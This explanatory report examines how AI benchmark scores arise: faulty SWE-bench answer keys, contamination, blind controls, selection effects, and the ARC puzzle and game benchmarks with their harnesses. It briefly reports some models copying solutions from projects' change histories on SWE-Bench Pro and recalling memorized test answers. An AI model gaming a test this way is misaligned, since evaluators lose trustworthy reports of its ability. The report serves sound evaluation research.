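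OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified for two reasons, contamination and faulty answer keys. The benchmark's answer key is a set of hidden tests, which are run on a model's code to decide whether the fix works. OpenAI had engineers review the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they judged 59.4% of them flawed. The most common fault was a hidden test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one task, the code had to contain a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task description.

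The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, which are more likely to be flawed than the rest. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the best score when OpenAI published its audit was 80.9%. But Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 on average, even if it solved every other task.

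The model may have guessed some of the required names from the surrounding code, or it may have remembered them. OpenAI had already seen GPT-5.2 solve 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, GPT-5.2 mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required and matched it to the right version of the software. If all 31 solutions came from memory, they added about six points to GPT-5.2's score. A faulty test can make contamination raise a score more, because a remembered copy of the original fix can pass where a correct but different fix fails.

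OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a similar review. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, yet top scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Scores can exceed 70% because some faults make a task easier, such as hidden tests that accept an incomplete fix. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

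Errors in grading software can change scores even more. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a fault in a widely used evaluation program gave MATH's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%. After they worked with the developers to fix it, the solutions scored 100%.

Answer keys become harder to trust as models overtake the people who write them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several problems wrong, but when the physicists rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answers were correct in all of these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50, and no model solved the remaining problem. Each wrong reference answer, if uncorrected, would have lowered its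 score by two percentage points, enough to hide how close it was to a perfect score.

### Answering without the evidence

A model can answer some benchmark questions without the material they refer to. For example, the wording or answer choices of a question about an image may give away the answer, or the answer may have been in the model's training data. Researchers check for this with a blind control, in which they rerun the test without the images.

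MMStar, a 2024 study of visual benchmarks by Chen and colleagues, found that a model could score 42.9% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, without being given the images. Guessing would score roughly 25%, so a large part of the test did not measure vision.

Newer models score much higher than guessing without the images can explain. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU. Even if 42.9% of the questions needed no image and the model got all of them right, it must have answered about 87% of the others correctly. However, the 42.9% is a 2024 model's score without the images, and a newer model might score higher without them.

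The same idea works for tests of web research. Claude Mythos Preview scored 86.9% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. When Anthropic removed its search tools and time to think, it still scored 24.0%, but some of those answers came from long responses in which it worked through the possibilities. Counting only short responses, it got 15.1% right, which Anthropic considers a better upper estimate of how much it had memorized.

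A programming task can also contain its own answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories of past changes. Akhtar and colleagues list similar flaws, such as repeated patterns in the questions, among the reasons leading models can become hard to tell apart.

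### How selection creates a gap

The makers of a new benchmark often keep the questions that people can answer and current models cannot. This makes the difference between people and models look larger than it is.

Suppose a team writes 1,000 questions. People can answer 80% of them. Two AI models, A and B, can each answer 60%, and whether one of the three can answer a question is unrelated to whether the others can. The team keeps only the questions that people got right and model A got wrong, which leaves 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 320 questions:

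| | All 1,000 questions | The 320 selected questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 100% |
| Model A | 60% | 0% |
| Model B | 60% | 60% |

The selection has turned a 20-point gap between people and model A into a 100-point gap. If model B comes out a year later, the top score will jump from 0% to 60%, although B is no better than A. The jump would be smaller in practice, because models tend to fail on similar questions.

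Humanity's Last Exam used a filter of this type. Contributors first had to try their questions on several leading models, and the makers rejected any that the models could answer (Phan et al., 2025). More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review. The filter helps explain why the best system in Stanford HAI's 2025 survey scored only 8.8%. It cannot explain the later rise from 38.3% to 60.9% without tools, because the models behind those scores did not exist when the makers filtered the questions.

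Selection affects human baselines too, as the 100% figure for ARC-AGI-2 showed. For BabyVision, Chen and colleagues kept a question only if two experts agreed on its answer. This is a sensible way to remove ambiguous questions, but it probably also removes some that people find difficult. The adult average of 94.1% may therefore be higher than it would be on an unfiltered set.

Chandra and colleagues built TheoPhysEval without this kind of filter. They asked physicists for the hardest problems they could provide, but kept even those that AI could solve because they wanted the set to represent real research. In the results published with the test, GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, leaving almost no room for a better model to score higher. The test still separated weaker models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 54%. Very low scores on a new benchmark may therefore be due as much to how its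 makers chose the questions as to the state of AI.

### Are rising scores mostly memorization?

Sceptics argue that companies train on ever more of the internet, so ever more of the tests end up in their models' training data. The results of Spiesberger and colleagues support a strong version of this argument. If practice on similar questions helps with a whole type of question, testing a model on new questions of that type will not show that practice raised its score. A model that does well on GSM1k can solve unfamiliar school arithmetic problems, but it may have had a great deal of practice on similar ones.

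Newly written competition problems are a harder test of the sceptical view. Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a set of six problems that require full proofs, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. The contest took place after Mythos Preview's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized the answers, though it had surely seen many older olympiad problems. The graders were three AI models. Two came from Anthropic, but the third, from Google, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions.

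Open research problems are a stronger test of whether models rely on memorization, because nobody had published a solution for a model to memorize. Chandra and colleagues list several that AI agents solved in 2026, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. These successes rule out the claim that models can only repeat answers they have seen, but they do not show that any particular benchmark score is free of contamination. They are also little indication of how often models succeed. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored only 3% on FrontierMath Erdős.

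Much of what models can do still depends on memory. On TheoPhysEval, GPT-6 Astra scored 92% without web access, although many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorized much of the physics literature. But the specialist papers did not contain the answers to the test problems, and the models had to adapt known methods to new cases. Human experts also rely on remembered methods, so this kind of memory is part of the ability the test measures.

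Contamination is unlikely to explain most of the rise in frontier scores. Its measured effects on capable models range from about 3 to 11 points, although heavier exposure could add more, while GPQA Diamond scores rose by 57 points in less than three years. Shortcuts can account for a large share of the points on a badly designed test, but they cannot explain success on problems that require a complete, checked proof. Selection mainly explains why new tests start with such low scores, and wrong answer keys explain why some tests stop distinguishing between models at scores well below 100%.

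These effects matter more when comparing the leading models with each other. The top five models on GPQA Diamond were only 2.3 points apart in September 2026, so a few leaked questions or wrong reference answers could change their order, even if all five have clearly improved.

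## What do the ARC grid puzzles measure, and how were they solved?

The ARC puzzles grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, which he set out in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He did not treat skill itself as good evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by building in knowledge or supplying practice. By his definition, a person who learns chess and draughts in an afternoon is more intelligent than a program that beats every human player at chess but cannot learn draughts.

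His paper also gives a formula. In simplified form, it averages this ratio over many tasks:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is roughly how far a task is from what the system has practised. A system rates higher if it can do less familiar tasks, or if it can do the same tasks with less knowledge and practice. Nobody can calculate the ratio for a real system, because Chollet defined its terms by the length of the shortest program that does a given job, and no general procedure can find that program.

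ARC is a practical substitute that is meant to hold the denominator of the ratio constant. Every solver sees the same few examples and needs only core knowledge. The share of correct answers would be a fair guide to efficiency if solvers had nothing else to draw on, but a developer can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, and the score counts only correct answers. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* adds a measure of efficiency by plotting each score against the cost per task, though this includes only the cost of running a system, not of training it.

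### A small task, worked through

The task below is modelled on one from ConceptARC, a 2023 set of easier puzzles in the ARC format. Each input is a row of coloured cells and each output is one cell. Models usually receive the colours as numbers, shown here in brackets.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | blue, red, green (1 2 3) | red (2) |
| Example 2 | yellow, green, blue (4 3 1) | green (3) |
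| Example 3 | blue, blue, green, yellow, yellow (1 1 3 4 4) | green (3) |
| Test | yellow, red, blue (4 2 1) | ? |

A solver might start with the rule "take the second cell", which works for the first two examples but wrongly gives blue for the third. The rule "take the middle cell" fits all three examples and gives red for the test.

A stranger rule also fits the examples: of the colours that occur least often, the answer is the one with the second-lowest number, or the only one if there is just one. In the first two examples every colour occurs once, and the second-lowest numbers are 2 and 3. In the third, only green occurs once. This rule also gives red for the test, so the grader would accept the answer. If the test row were red, blue, green (2 1 3), the middle cell would be blue, but the stranger rule would still give red.

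Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) report in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that Claude Sonnet 4 gave the stranger rule for the original task and got the right answer. People are unlikely to think of that rule because they see colours, not numbers. A few examples can never rule out every alternative, so ARC depends on an unstated convention that the solver should choose the simplest rule in terms of core knowledge.

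### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

In the 2020 contest, which used the first set, the winner solved only 20% of the private tasks, but the entries together solved 49%, mostly by trying huge numbers of short programs. Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half the test might reward computing power rather than abstract reasoning. The organisers also used the same 100 private tasks in every contest from 2020 to 2024. They estimate that they gave out about 10,000 scores on those tasks, and a team could get a little information from each score about whether its latest change improved its results on them.

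ARC-AGI-2 kept the format and made the rules more complex. Its grids are generally larger and contain more objects, and a task usually combines several rules. In one task, the solver must crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into the hole that matches it. In another, each object's position depends on the previous object's position, so the solver must place them in order. Other tasks include a symbol whose meaning the solver must work out from the examples, or a rule that changes depending on context.

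Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on members of the public between November 2024 and May 2025. Up to 34 people at a time worked alone at computers in a conference room. Successful attempts took a median of 2.2 minutes. Occupation, programming skill and mathematical background had no clear relationship with performance. The researchers used the results to match the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets for difficulty, so that average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between them.

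The 66% human success rate on single test grids applies to the final sets. It rises to 75% when Chollet and colleagues group the results by task, and falls to 62% when they include the puzzles they later dropped. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that the ARC website gives an average of 60% without making clear which tasks it covers. These averages probably understate what people can do, because viewing a puzzle for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, even if the person then skipped it.

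### The scores and what they cost

| Date | System | Test set | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ARC-AGI-1** | | | | |
| 2020 | contest winner | private | 20% | – |
| early 2024 | best system | private | about 34% | – |
| late 2024 | the ARChitects, contest winner | private | 53.5% | – |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, low compute | semi-private | 76% | $200 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, high compute | semi-private | 88% | $20,000 |
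| by May 2025 | o3 as released, medium effort | semi-private | 53% | – |
| 2025 | Pang's refinement system | semi-private | 77.1% | $2.56 |
| **ARC-AGI-2** | | | | |
| May 2025 | o3, medium effort | semi-private | 3% | – |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | semi-private | 31% | $0.81 |
| late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | semi-private | 54% | $31 |
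| late 2025 | GPT-5.2, extra-high effort | semi-private | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | semi-private | 95.8% | – |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, contest winner | private | 91.25% | about $0.42 at most |

The o3 preview was the first system to pass the usual human baseline on ARC-AGI-1, but it cost $20,000 per task. The version OpenAI released to the public was weaker. Costs then fell quickly. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists a system by E. Pang that slightly beat the preview's low-compute score for about an eightieth of the price.

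On ARC-AGI-2, o3's score fell to 3%. Chollet and colleagues treat a score this low as noise because systems can solve a few tasks by accident. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figure of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The annual contest is a stricter test than the commercial leaderboard because teams must submit a complete system that runs without internet access on limited hardware. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on the private tasks. Four teams had passed it when the foundation released the 2026 results on 4 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, a score also reported in EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). The company Tufa Labs came second. The leaderboard page lists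 a computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks for contest entries, which works out to the table's 42 cents per task.

The winning contest scores from 2025 and 2026 are the best pair for measuring progress, because both were achieved on private tasks with cheap hardware. The winning score rose from 24% to 91% in 13 months.

### Program search

The oldest successful method treats each puzzle as a search for a short computer program. The developer writes a small language of grid operations, such as "rotate", "fill the enclosed area" or "keep the largest object". The system then combines these operations into programs and runs each one on the example inputs, usually starting with the shortest. If a program reproduces every example output exactly, the system runs it on the test input and submits the result.

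Longer programs are harder to find by search because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly. With 100 operations, there are a million three-step programs and a trillion six-step ones. ARC-AGI-2 tasks combine more rules and so need longer programs. The winning program of 2020 scored 17% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 but only 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

Later systems search more selectively. In *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), a language model writes the first programs, and a genetic algorithm then changes and recombines them, keeping the variants whose outputs are closest to the example outputs. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) gives results for a system of this kind on 60 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The language model's own programs solved two tasks, and the genetic search solved four more.

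Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a system that uses no neural network and instead searches for the programs that most compactly describe a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks at $0.000035 per task. The contest winner scored 91%, and the gap is a rough measure of how far cheap search falls short on ARC-AGI-2.

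### Training on the test puzzle's own examples

Test-time training adjusts a trained neural network again for each new puzzle, whereas a network normally stays fixed while it answers questions. The system makes many more examples from the puzzle's three or so example pairs by rotating the grids or swapping colours, then trains the network briefly on the enlarged set. The network then produces an answer for the test input, often several times from different orientations, and the system submits the answers that come up most consistently.

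This method won the contests of 2024 and 2025. The 2025 winner, NVARC, built on the previous winner's system. Chollet and colleagues report that NVARC relied heavily on artificial puzzles for the earlier training. The rules allow this, but it counts as a great deal of added experience in Chollet's ratio.

Some researchers leave out the earlier training. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its own answer, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on the example pairs of the public puzzles in an hour and a half on one graphics card, and the whole run cost 67 cents.

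Such networks still seem to need more examples than people do. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles with any number of examples. They trained a network of 18 million parameters on 1,600 of these puzzles. It got all ten test grids right on 2% of the puzzles when given three examples per puzzle, and on 58.3% when given 24.

### Propose, test, revise

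In a refinement loop, a language model proposes a rule for the puzzle, often as a short Python program. The software around the model runs the program on the examples and reports where the output differs from the correct grid. The model then revises the rule, and this repeats until the program fits every example or the budget runs out. Many systems keep a pool of candidate rules and develop the best of them.

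Pang's system works this way and also saves useful pieces of code in a library for later puzzles. Another developer, Jeremy Berman, had the model write its rules in English instead of Python. An English rule can express ideas that are awkward to program, but a language model has to apply it to the grids and may make mistakes. His system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2 using Grok 4.

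The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% by running the unchanged model in a loop, although each task then cost 38 times as much. Reasoning models do something similar within their written reasoning, testing an idea against the examples and starting again if it fails. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. GPT-5.2 soon came close to Poetiq's score without an outside loop, at about a sixteenth of the cost.

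### The offline coding agents of 2026

By 2026, contest entrants could run a capable language model on the contest's own hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks. Several agents work on a puzzle independently, each writing and testing programs in its own folder. A refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers.

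Much of the work went into fitting the model onto the contest's four graphics cards, which had 96 gigabytes of memory between them. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model, has 176 billion parameters and would take up about 350 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter. Frieder removed some of the model's specialised subnetworks, stored most of the rest at three bits per parameter, and retrained the compressed model to limit the damage. At three bits per parameter, even the full model would take up only about 66 gigabytes. To save time, a smaller model drafted text ahead of the main one. The selected entry also used weights that Frieder had improved with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

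Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result, which seems right about the engineering. But the 2025 systems followed the same cycle of proposing, testing and revising as these agents, and scored far lower. The most obvious difference is a better open model that fits on the contest's hardware.

### What a correct answer shows

All these methods check rules against the examples and, as the small task showed, an unintended rule can pass. Beger and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave the 480 ConceptARC tasks to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model for the output grid and the rule in words. They sorted the rules by hand into those that matched the puzzle designer's idea, those that fitted the examples but not that idea, and those that did not fit the examples.

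One task required removing the top and bottom objects. Claude Sonnet 4 stated this rule correctly, but Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule happened to fit the examples but gave the wrong answer for the test.

When the grids were given as text, o3 scored 77.1% without programming tools and 75.6% with them, while people recruited online scored 73%. When o3 used tools, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. If only answers with the intended rule counted, o3's score would be at most 55%.

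The human figure is uncertain because the rules for about 19% of people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those answers had relied on shortcuts, the human rate would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the real gap could be well below 20 points. People also saw pictures while the models saw numbers, and people given rows of digits might notice numerical patterns too.

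The rule a model states may not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the model's output grid in more than 90% of the cases they examined, including wrong answers, so the rules are a reasonable guide. Individual examples deserve less weight. When the researchers ran a sample of tasks three times, the overall rates were stable, but a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

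Given images instead of text, the models did far worse. These are the results with programming tools:

| Model | Correct grid, text | Correct grid, image | Intended rule, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

Given images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the grid's size. o3 scored only 5.6% without tools, but did much better when it could measure the picture with image-processing software. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' grasp of the rules in text but understated it in images. Nearly all published ARC scores come from text, so they are weak evidence of whether a model can see the patterns.

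### What later models and hidden tests add

The three models date from the first half of 2025. ConceptARC tasks are simple enough for many rules to fit, and an answer of one cell has only ten possible values, so a wrong rule will sometimes produce the right answer. On ARC-AGI-2, a rule must get every cell of a larger grid right, often after several steps that affect each other. A shortcut can rarely do that unless it amounts to the intended rule for that puzzle. Beger and colleagues accept that shortcuts may work less well on the original ARC tasks. A score above 90% on such puzzles is hard to explain if models usually find the wrong rule, whatever terms they express it in.

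The recent scores also cannot come from memorized answers, because the contest systems ran offline on the private tasks. Teams got their feedback during the contest from the semi-private set, so it did not gradually leak information about the private tasks used for the final result, as happened with ARC-AGI-1.

Keeping tasks hidden does not prevent a model from training heavily on similar ones. When Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning used the correct ARC colour for each number, such as green for 3, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material. The researchers believe this helps models solve the private tasks, which resemble the public ones, but they could not say by how much. Beger and colleagues also report preliminary signs that models depend on the standard numbering of the colours in both ARC sets.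 Rerunning the leading models with the colours randomly renumbered in every private task would test this directly, because a model that has grasped a rule about shapes should score just as well.

As another check, Mondorf and colleagues gave models ten test grids for each rule instead of one or two. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It solved 63% of individual grids. If it had a 63% chance on every grid, it would solve all ten only about 1% of the time, so it must have mastered some rules and only partly grasped others. It did best on finding the centre of something (83%) and worst on counting (33%) and judging whether things are the same or different (36%).

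Getting all ten right is a demanding standard. A model that knows the rule but makes a mistake on one grid in 20 would meet it on only 60% of puzzles, and people make mistakes too. Mondorf and colleagues also tested only open models of modest size, so their results are weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra. They found some evidence of real abstraction in Qwen3.5-27B, where puzzles that called for the same kind of action, such as recolouring or moving objects, produced similar internal states even when the grids looked different. They have not shown that the model uses this similarity to find its answers.

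The case that models can now infer unfamiliar rules in this format is therefore strong. The results don't show that they do so efficiently, in Chollet's sense, because a frontier model's training includes far more text and practice than any person could get through. Small networks trained from scratch come closer to testing efficiency. Faisal reports that one with 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in 2026. That is more than four times the Tiny Recursive Model's 8% the year before, but only about half of what members of the public scored when tested in person.

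## Can models work out the rules of an unfamiliar game?

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. Players can learn only by trying things what the shapes on the screen are, what the controls do and what counts as winning. A grid puzzle, by contrast, gives the solver all the evidence at the start.

The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, describes 135 games: 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes do not help. The public games have between six and ten levels. The first level is an easy introduction, and in later levels the player must combine what they learned earlier.

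As in the grid puzzles, the designers left out language, learned symbols and conventions such as green for "go". They publish each game under a code, such as ls20, because a descriptive title could give away the goal. They also ran programs that pressed buttons at random, and aimed for levels that such a program would win at most once in 10,000 tries. Introductory levels could be easier; a random program wins the first level of ls20 about once in 355 tries.

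The paper names four abilities that the games are meant to test, and a public game called cd82 involves all of them. The player has to turn a bucket the right way and then apply paint to recreate a picture in the top-left corner, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

- Exploration is trying the controls and noticing that one turns the bucket and another applies paint.
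- Modelling is forming a rule from those observations, in this case that the bucket's direction determines where the paint goes.
- Goal-setting is working out what to aim for, since the game never identifies the corner picture as the target.
- Planning and execution is choosing the order of the moves and changing course if the result is not as expected.

### How the score works

A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score. If the model completes a level in *a* actions and the human baseline is *h* actions, the formula is:

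level score = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

A level that the model does not complete scores zero. With a baseline of 20 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 100%. The ratio of baseline actions to model actions is squared, so a model that takes 30 scores 44% and one that takes 40 scores 25%. In official tests, ARC Prize stops a model after five times the baseline, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. The paper explains that without the squaring, a model that needed twice as many actions as people would still get half the credit.

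The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 16 | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 40 | 56% |
| 4 | 4 | 45 | 90 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 60 | not completed | 0% |

The weighted scores add up to 4.94. Dividing by the total weight of 15 gives the model 33% for the game, although it completed four of the five levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

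Real attempts can score far lower. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 2.04% on the game ka59, where it completed only the first of seven levels and took 37 actions. The weights of the seven levels add up to 28, so the first level is worth at most 3.6% of the game. The gap between 3.6% and 2.04% implies a human baseline of about 28 actions. A model could therefore finish the first level of every game and still score only a few per cent overall.

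The factor of 1.15 limits how much credit a model can earn by playing faster than people. The maximum level score is 115% in the paper's text and in ARC Prize's scoring documentation, but the paper's formula squares the 1.15 and so allows 132%. The difference has little effect because a game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so the extra credit can only make up for slow levels in the same game.

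momom2, a user of the forum LessWrong, objects that the squared penalty and the heavy weights on late levels make the score informative only near the human level, while the caps hide anything beyond it. The first part of this criticism applies to the early results, which were so low that they said little about how models differed. The second became relevant in September, when a model began to play faster than the human baseline on nearly every level.

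### Which people set the baseline

The median player among those who completed the level sets the baseline, which the paper confusingly calls the "upper-median best". If an even number of players completed it, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two, such as the third-fastest of four.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation first used a stricter baseline, the second-best player on each level. It switched to the median after finding a level where one unlucky early choice put the lowest action count out of reach. It also raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115%. Together, the two changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

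The median leaves out people who gave up, so some baselines depend on very few players. In the public game bp35, only two of 14 players completed every level, so the slower of those two would set the baseline for the last level.

According to the technical paper, 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and played each game only once. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people, usually out of about ten, had completed all its levels. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

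*Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) summed up the launch results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%". As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% is not an average. In ARC Prize's records for the 25 public games, people completed every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played the easiest game, r11l, completed it. The private games are harder for people too, so people probably complete them less often.

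An average score has to include partial progress and the number of actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI did not explain the calculation, and a lower human score makes its models look better. But the figure is plausible given the 42% completion rate, because people who gave up still earned credit for the levels they had finished, while players who used many actions lost some. momom2, with help from Claude, roughly estimated a range of 40% to 80% from ARC Prize's graphs.

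A model scoring 60% on the public games would therefore probably beat a typical tester, even though ARC Prize counts a score of 100% as human performance.

### Why models scored below 1%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest semi-private score at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. In a trial contest in 2025, a much simpler system scored 12.58% on three hidden games, though these were not the set that ARC Prize later used for the language models. The system was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen and used this to guide its search.

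ARC Prize then examined 160 replays from GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. Staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common types of failure.

In the most frequent type of failure, a model identified what an action did but not why it mattered. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 identified by its fourth step that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never combined these observations into a plan for copying the target picture, and it scored zero. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game completed it.

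In the second type of failure, the models mistook a new game for one they knew. They compared the games to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and many others. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as if it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks. A comparison like this could be a useful first guess, but the models spent many of their actions testing rules from the wrong game.

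The third type was completing a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 on the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough to be completed this way. The second level required the player to match shapes and push objects, and the model kept clicking on targets until the run ended.

The two models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on one theory early and act on it, even if it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but often failed to commit to any of them. In ar25, a game based on mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect and then went back to considering Tetris and Tower of Hanoi.

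GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard tests, so ARC Prize ran it again in a special mode and asked it for fuller explanations. This weakens the comparison, because the official score and the reasoning come from different runs, and the request to explain may have changed how the model played. In July, OpenAI investigated a possible cause outside the models.

### What the standard harness left out

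Karten reports in *Continual Harness* that the best model on ARC Prize's verified leaderboard had reached only 1.5% by 30 June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8% in July. The low score still puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved open mathematical problems and finished commercial video games. OpenAI therefore examined how the official harness handled the model's memory.

OpenAI found two problems with the harness. First, it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model kept a record of its past moves and short notes about them, but not the plans and ideas behind them, so it had to interpret the game again on each turn. Second, the harness deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a screen takes up 4,096 characters, so the history could hold only about 40 screens. The human baseline for one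 level of the game vc33 is about 50 actions, so a model could lose the start of that level before finishing it.

OpenAI ran the public games again with two changes. The model kept its reasoning between actions, and when the history grew too long, the software summarised it (compaction) instead of deleting the start. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

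The model's weights were the same in both runs, so the difference came from the harness. OpenAI does not give a separate score for each change, so it is unclear which helped more. The result also comes from the public games, on which the model did better than on the semi-private ones even with the official harness. The score of 38.3% was still below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

The experiment suggests that the harness contributed to the failures ARC Prize analysed. A model that loses its reasoning after each move would probably keep reconsidering its theory, as GPT-5.5 did. But forgetting does not explain why Opus 4.7 misread a click as teleportation or carried the mistake into the next level.

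### Harnesses built for the games

Other developers changed much more than OpenAI's two settings. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the model writes a small program that predicts what each action will do. After every move, the system compares the prediction with the actual screen, and the model corrects the program if they differ. Once the predictions are reliable, the model can search for a solution in the program without using any actions in the real game. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games with this system, more than six times its score with the standard harness.

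Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a similar method in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. To reach 99%, they ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, reran every game that scored below 80% with the stronger Claude Fable 5, and kept the better result. This makes the score higher than a single run would. NVIDIA (2026) reports that another of its systems, AVO, raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

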